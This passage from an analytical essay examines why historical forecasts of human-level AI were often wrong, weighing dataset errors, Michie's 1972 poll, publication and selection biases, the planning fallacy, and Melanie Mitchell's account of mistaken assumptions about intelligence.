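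The predicted dates varied widely, and even forecasts labelled "expert" were often fifty years apart. The most common predicted wait was 16 to 25 years, given in 21 of the 62 expert forecasts (34%) and 13 of the other 33 (39%). The waits in the 15 forecasts that had already failed followed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts showed no sign of forecasting better than anyone else, and that recent forecasts probably had the same faults as the failed ones.

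They tested two popular explanations for the dates. One, the Maes–Garreau law, is that people expect AI to arrive around the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Of 55 forecasters whose life expectancy could be estimated, only 12 gave a date within five years of their expected death. If the law held, older people would also expect much shorter waits. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version of the collection with 65 forecasts, the correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait is −.017.

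The other explanation is that twenty years is close enough to make a researcher's work seem important and distant enough that nobody will prove the forecast wrong during the researcher's career. The peak at 16 to 25 years fits this, but Armstrong and Sotala call it weak evidence. Forecasters may also choose twenty because it is a round number. Armstrong's method may have added to the peak, because a forecast of AI "within forty years" becomes twenty if one reads it as a range. A constant predicted wait can also be correct, if the problem has the same known chance of being solved every year.

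### The mislabelled column

Armstrong put the data online and, in *AI timeline prediction data*, encouraged readers to make their own estimates from them. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the spreadsheet did not divide people into experts and non-experts. It had eight labels for how a forecaster had arrived at a date, and one of them, "expert authority", had 62 entries, the same as the number of supposed experts. The label apparently covered experts who gave no reason beyond their own judgment and laypeople who relied on experts. An AI researcher who argued from the growth of computing power would therefore have counted as a non-expert. Five people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

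Grace noticed only about ten people who were obviously in the wrong group, so the label did have something to do with expertise. But it was too muddled to show that experts and laypeople forecast alike. Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by occupation, separating people who work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines as broadly capable as humans, from other AI researchers:

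| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look different, but they are small. The percentages are consistent with groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8 forecasts. If those sizes are right, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between AGI researchers and other AI researchers about 16% of the time. The safest conclusion is that the data no longer support the claim that experts were indistinguishable from everyone else, but don't show that experts were more accurate either.

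The comparison with failed forecasts has a different flaw, which AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains with a made-up case much like this one. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 equal numbers of people forecast AI in ten, twenty and thirty years. By the end of 2010, the ten-year forecasts from all three dates have failed, but only the twenty-year forecasts from 1980 and 1990 and the thirty-year forecasts from 1980 have. The failures are mostly short forecasts, even though people forecast the same way at all three dates. So if failed forecasts have the same mix of short and long forecasts as the whole collection, newer forecasters must have behaved differently from older ones, which is nearly the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred.

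### Michie's poll of 1972

AI Impacts' cleaned version of the collection has only six public statements from before 1980, and all six predicted waits shorter than the whole set's median of 30 years. A 1972 poll gives a very different picture of what researchers expected.

Donald Michie, who worked on machine intelligence at Edinburgh and was one of the researchers who had bet against David Levy at chess, published some results of a poll in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973). The poll asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field how many years it would take to build a computing system with intelligence "at adult human level". According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, the answers divided roughly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counts 63 answers to this question, with a median of 50 years.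 Nearly three-quarters of the respondents chose 50 years or more.

The poll's median answer implied a date of 2022. If machines reach this level in 2047, the median date in a recent large survey of AI researchers, that answer will have been too short by a factor of 1.5, which is about the error the thesis students made. Simon's 1960 forecast of 20 years will have been too short by a factor of 4.4.

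The six public statements are hard to reconcile with the poll. If a quarter of researchers expected human-level AI within 30 years, the chance that six picked at random would all do so is

$$0.25^6 \approx 0.0002$$

or about 1 in 4,000. The poll seems to have offered only five answers, with nothing between 20 years and 50, so the true share may have been higher. But even if it was a half, the chance is only 1 in 64. Either researchers had become more cautious since the earliest statements, or the people who made public statements were unusually optimistic.

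The poll has its own weaknesses. Michie says little about how it was done, and AI Impacts could not establish whether he ran it himself. He also wrote that there was no "objective basis" for predicting how fast the field would develop. Distant dates may also have been convenient for researchers. In June 1972 Michie, McCarthy and eight others met at Lake Como in Italy to discuss the social effects of their work. Powell (2023), of the Alan Turing Institute, argues that they were disingenuous in claiming it was "too early" to speculate about such effects, and that they put off dealing with the risks to some uncertain future date. Still, another study from the time is consistent with the poll. Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, asked AI experts to date particular products, and described machines as "still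 remote" from human-level thought.

### Optimists in the field and in print

People who expect AI soon have more reason to work on it. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that the field therefore attracts people who were optimistic before they knew much about it, and that AGI research attracts the most optimistic of them. Their average forecast would then be too early even if they planned and reasoned well after joining the field.

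Publication can have the same effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 researchers out of 100 expect human-level AI in 20 years, 40 in 50 years and 30 in 100 years. If half of the first group publish their forecasts but only a tenth of the others do, 15 of the 22 published forecasts will be for 20 years. A historian who collected them would find a median of 20 years, although the median among all 100 researchers was 50.

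AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives reasons to expect early forecasts to be published more often. Someone who thinks AI will arrive in ten years is more worried or excited about it than someone who expects it in a hundred, and publishers find the claim more interesting. People who collect forecasts can add to the bias. Kurzweil once bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test, a test of humanlike conversation, by 2029. The original database recorded 2029 as Kurzweil's prediction but omitted Kapor's prediction that no machine would pass by then.

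Comparing public statements with surveys gives an estimate of the effect, because surveys also reach people with nothing exciting to say. AI Impacts compared seven surveys with statements by similar people. Three of the surveys gave dates 7 to 23 years later than the statements, and the rest gave roughly the same dates. AI Impacts puts the typical difference at less than a decade. Surveys can be extremely pessimistic. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* describes a poll at a 2006 conference in which 41% of respondents said computers would take more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and 41% said they never would. Many respondents were probably students, though, and may have thought the question was partly about consciousness.

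Differences between groups of forecasters suggest that people are already optimistic when they enter the field. Among forecasts made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. The planning fallacy could also explain this gap, because AGI researchers are forecasting their own goal. But it can't explain why the futurists, who had no project to misjudge, gave the earliest median date, 2030. There were only six futurists, so this only hints that enthusiasm matters more than involvement.

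AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) calls these two selection effects the only plausible substantial biases its researchers know of. I think that goes too far. They measured bias by comparing groups, which can't reveal an error that every group shares, as people would share the planning fallacy. Selection effects also don't explain why Simon believed his own date. They explain least about internal plans such as the Summer Vision Project, which Papert wrote to organise his summer workers, not to attract readers.

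### The cases and the four predictions

The first section derived four predictions from the view that the planning fallacy accounts for most of AI's late schedules. The cases since then give a mixed verdict:

| Prediction | Supporting case | Opposing case |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are of similar size in other fields | Simon's chess forecast, Kahneman's textbook and the National Ignition Facility were all out by a factor of about four | The Summer Vision Project's August goal took more than 200 times as long as planned |
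| People misjudge their own work more than others' | McCarthy and his colleagues lost their bet on AI to Levy, an outsider | Coulom, who wrote a leading Go program, was too pessimistic about Go |
| Forecasters learn little from missed dates | Bar-Hillel promised commercial machine translation "in the Near Future" in 1960, after Dostert's date had passed | Newell helped set a realistic five-year goal for speech in 1971, after his chess forecast failed |
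| Few results arrive early | Simon's chess and theorem predictions both took almost four times as long as he allowed | A program won at Go in 2016, and scores on the MATH test jumped in 2022 |

The prediction about the size of errors fits the evidence best. Many errors in AI were no larger than those for reactors or fusion machines, and the RAND panels of 1964 were about as wrong about space and energy as about AI. But the errors in translation and vision were unusually large. Dividing by Edward David's factor of 2.5 to 4 for new kinds of software, to allow for novelty, leaves a factor of about 1.3 to 3.6 unexplained in Dostert's error of five to nine times, and a factor of at least 50 in the error of the Summer Vision Project. David was describing effort rather than time, so these figures are only a rough guide to how much the general explanation leaves out.

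We have too little evidence to say whether researchers misjudged their own work more than other people's. We would need an outsider's forecast for the same project, and historians have seldom found one. The Harpy team met its own deadline, though on a restricted task. Levy was right about his 1968 bet but was later too pessimistic about computer chess.

The poll suggests that AI researchers learned from experience better than their reputation implies. A report on past AI forecasts by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (2016) cites Moravec's claim that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. By 1972 McCarthy thought that nobody knew how long it would take, because some fundamental discoveries had yet to be made. Nobody polled the field in 1960, however, so we can't tell how much typical opinion had changed.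 Public statements from before and after 2000 gave similar waits, but this is weak evidence that people had stopped learning, because most of the statements were made within about twenty years of one another and opinion had little time to change.

Armstrong and Sotala offer a reason learning would be slow. They list conditions under which experts tend to judge well, including repeated tasks, quick feedback and problems that can be divided into parts. Forecasts of human-level AI meet almost none of these conditions. This reason applies equally to any distant, one-off event, so it supports the general explanation.

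The AI milestones that arrived earlier than forecast are strong evidence against a general lateness bias, but weaker evidence against the planning fallacy, because the forecasts they beat were all about the field rather than a team's own project. No team in this record finished an AI project far ahead of its own written schedule, but companies rarely publish such schedules, so we might not hear of one that did.

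### Mitchell's argument

Mitchell traces overconfident AI forecasts to four mistaken assumptions about intelligence. One is the first-step fallacy, which the engineer Stuart Dreyfus compared to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress towards landing on the Moon.

Another cause particular to AI is the assumption that what is easy for people will be easy for machines. Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to give computers adult performance on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and movement. He attributed this to evolution, which has had far longer to refine perception than reasoning. Michie had made a similar point in 1973, writing that everyone is a grandmaster at finding their way around and handling objects, but thinks these tasks are simple because they don't know how skilled they are. The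 computer that guided Apollo to the Moon could use simple equations, whereas a robot sent to the tobacconist's and back would have to deal with blocked stairs, locked doors and bad weather.

The other two assumptions concern language and the body. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that researchers gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and then believed the names were accurate. He suggested calling such a part "G0034" to see whether anyone could still be convinced that it understood anything. Mitchell also doubts that intelligence is possible without a body, as most AI researchers assume it is. This claim is more controversial than the others, which don't depend on it.

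Mitchell's account has an advantage over the planning fallacy because it suggests which forecasts will go wrong and in which direction. Forecasts should be much too early for abilities people use without effort, such as recognising a cup or knowing that a toy box won't fit inside a writing pen. They can be too late for abilities people find difficult, as Hofstadter's was for chess and Hut's for Go. The planning fallacy doesn't predict forecasts that are too late.

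Historical accounts of the field also support her. An Open Philanthropy report quotes Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck's 1983 account of young researchers who believed that if they understood great chess playing, they would have reached the core of human intellectual behaviour. On that view, a ten-year forecast for chess also implied that general intelligence was near. The report also quotes H. P. Newquist's history on the fact that nobody knew how people think, which most researchers at first considered a minor problem that they would overcome within years.

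Mitchell's account is easier to use for explaining a forecast afterwards than for making one. In 1960 Bar-Hillel thought that machines could not match human translators because translation needs knowledge of the world. In 2021 Mitchell listed translation, with chess and Go, among the tasks that had turned out relatively easy for machines. She put conversation among the hardest, but within a few years language models could hold a conversation. Her account shows that human effort is a poor measure of difficulty for machines, but it doesn't provide a better one.

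### Whether the two explanations compete

A defender of the general explanation can reply that Mitchell is describing what an inside view looks like in a young field. Forecasting from the steps of a job requires a list of steps, which builders get from earlier buildings. AI researchers in 1960 had no earlier thinking machines, so they based their lists partly on how their own thinking seemed to them, and they barely included perception because they perceived without effort. The first-step fallacy looks much like Simon's habit of assuming that the remaining work would go as quickly as the work already done.

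The reply is partly persuasive. If every false belief about a task counts as an inside view, no evidence could count against the general explanation. A researcher can also be wrong about vision even when there is no record of similar cases to neglect.

The two explanations mostly answer different questions. The planning fallacy may explain why researchers left so little room for obstacles, and mistaken ideas about intelligence may explain which obstacles they missed. Kahneman's textbook team also made no allowance for obstacles, which in its case were illness, divorce and bureaucracy. In AI they were often perception or common sense. Someone in 1966 who either knew how late other research projects had been or understood vision could have added years to the Summer Vision Project's schedule.

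Armstrong and Sotala's distinction between grind and insight helps to show how the two errors combine. Grind is progress that comes from enough work and money, and insight is progress that needs a new idea. They say that forecasts of grind can be fairly good, and that anyone who forecasts AI from computing power must first show that no new ideas are needed. Treating a problem that needs insight as grind is a mistake about intelligence. Having made it, a researcher can then underestimate the grind as well. (Armstrong and Sotala cite Buehler and colleagues for the claim that managers estimate well when they aren't directly involved in a project, but the observers in that study were no more accurate than the people doing the task.)

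The explanations imply different sizes and directions of error. If a general bias explains nearly all of the error, an AI project should be about as late as an equally novel project in another field, whatever ability it involves. If Mitchell is right, how late the project is should depend heavily on that ability.

Researchers could test that difference with a list of old AI forecasts chosen without regard to their outcomes. People who don't know the results would rate how effortless each ability is for humans and how novel each project was. If Mitchell's account is right, the forecasts for effortless abilities should be the most over-optimistic, even among equally novel projects. The cases in this record aren't suitable for the test because most of them are famous and we already know how they turned out.

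Comparing the obstacles listed in plans with what actually caused the delays would also help. When a planner named the obstacle but allowed too little time for it, as Weaver and the Georgetown linguists did with ambiguity, the planning fallacy is the better explanation. If the planner and other teams in the same field all left the obstacle out, a shared misunderstanding of the task is more likely.

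An experiment could separate the causes more clearly. AI teams could forecast their own next results after reading either the record of how late similar projects had been or an explanation of why perception and common sense are hard for machines. A third group would read neither. The text that brought forecasts closer to the outcomes would show which kind of ignorance contributed more to the error. To avoid selection bias, the organisers would have to choose the teams beforehand and count every forecast, including the cautious ones. Large surveys already take some of these precautions. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected predictions from 2,778 researchers in October 2023 and checked whether some groups were more likely to take part than others. But the survey asked about the whole field, so even a perfect sample can't show how well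 researchers plan their own work.
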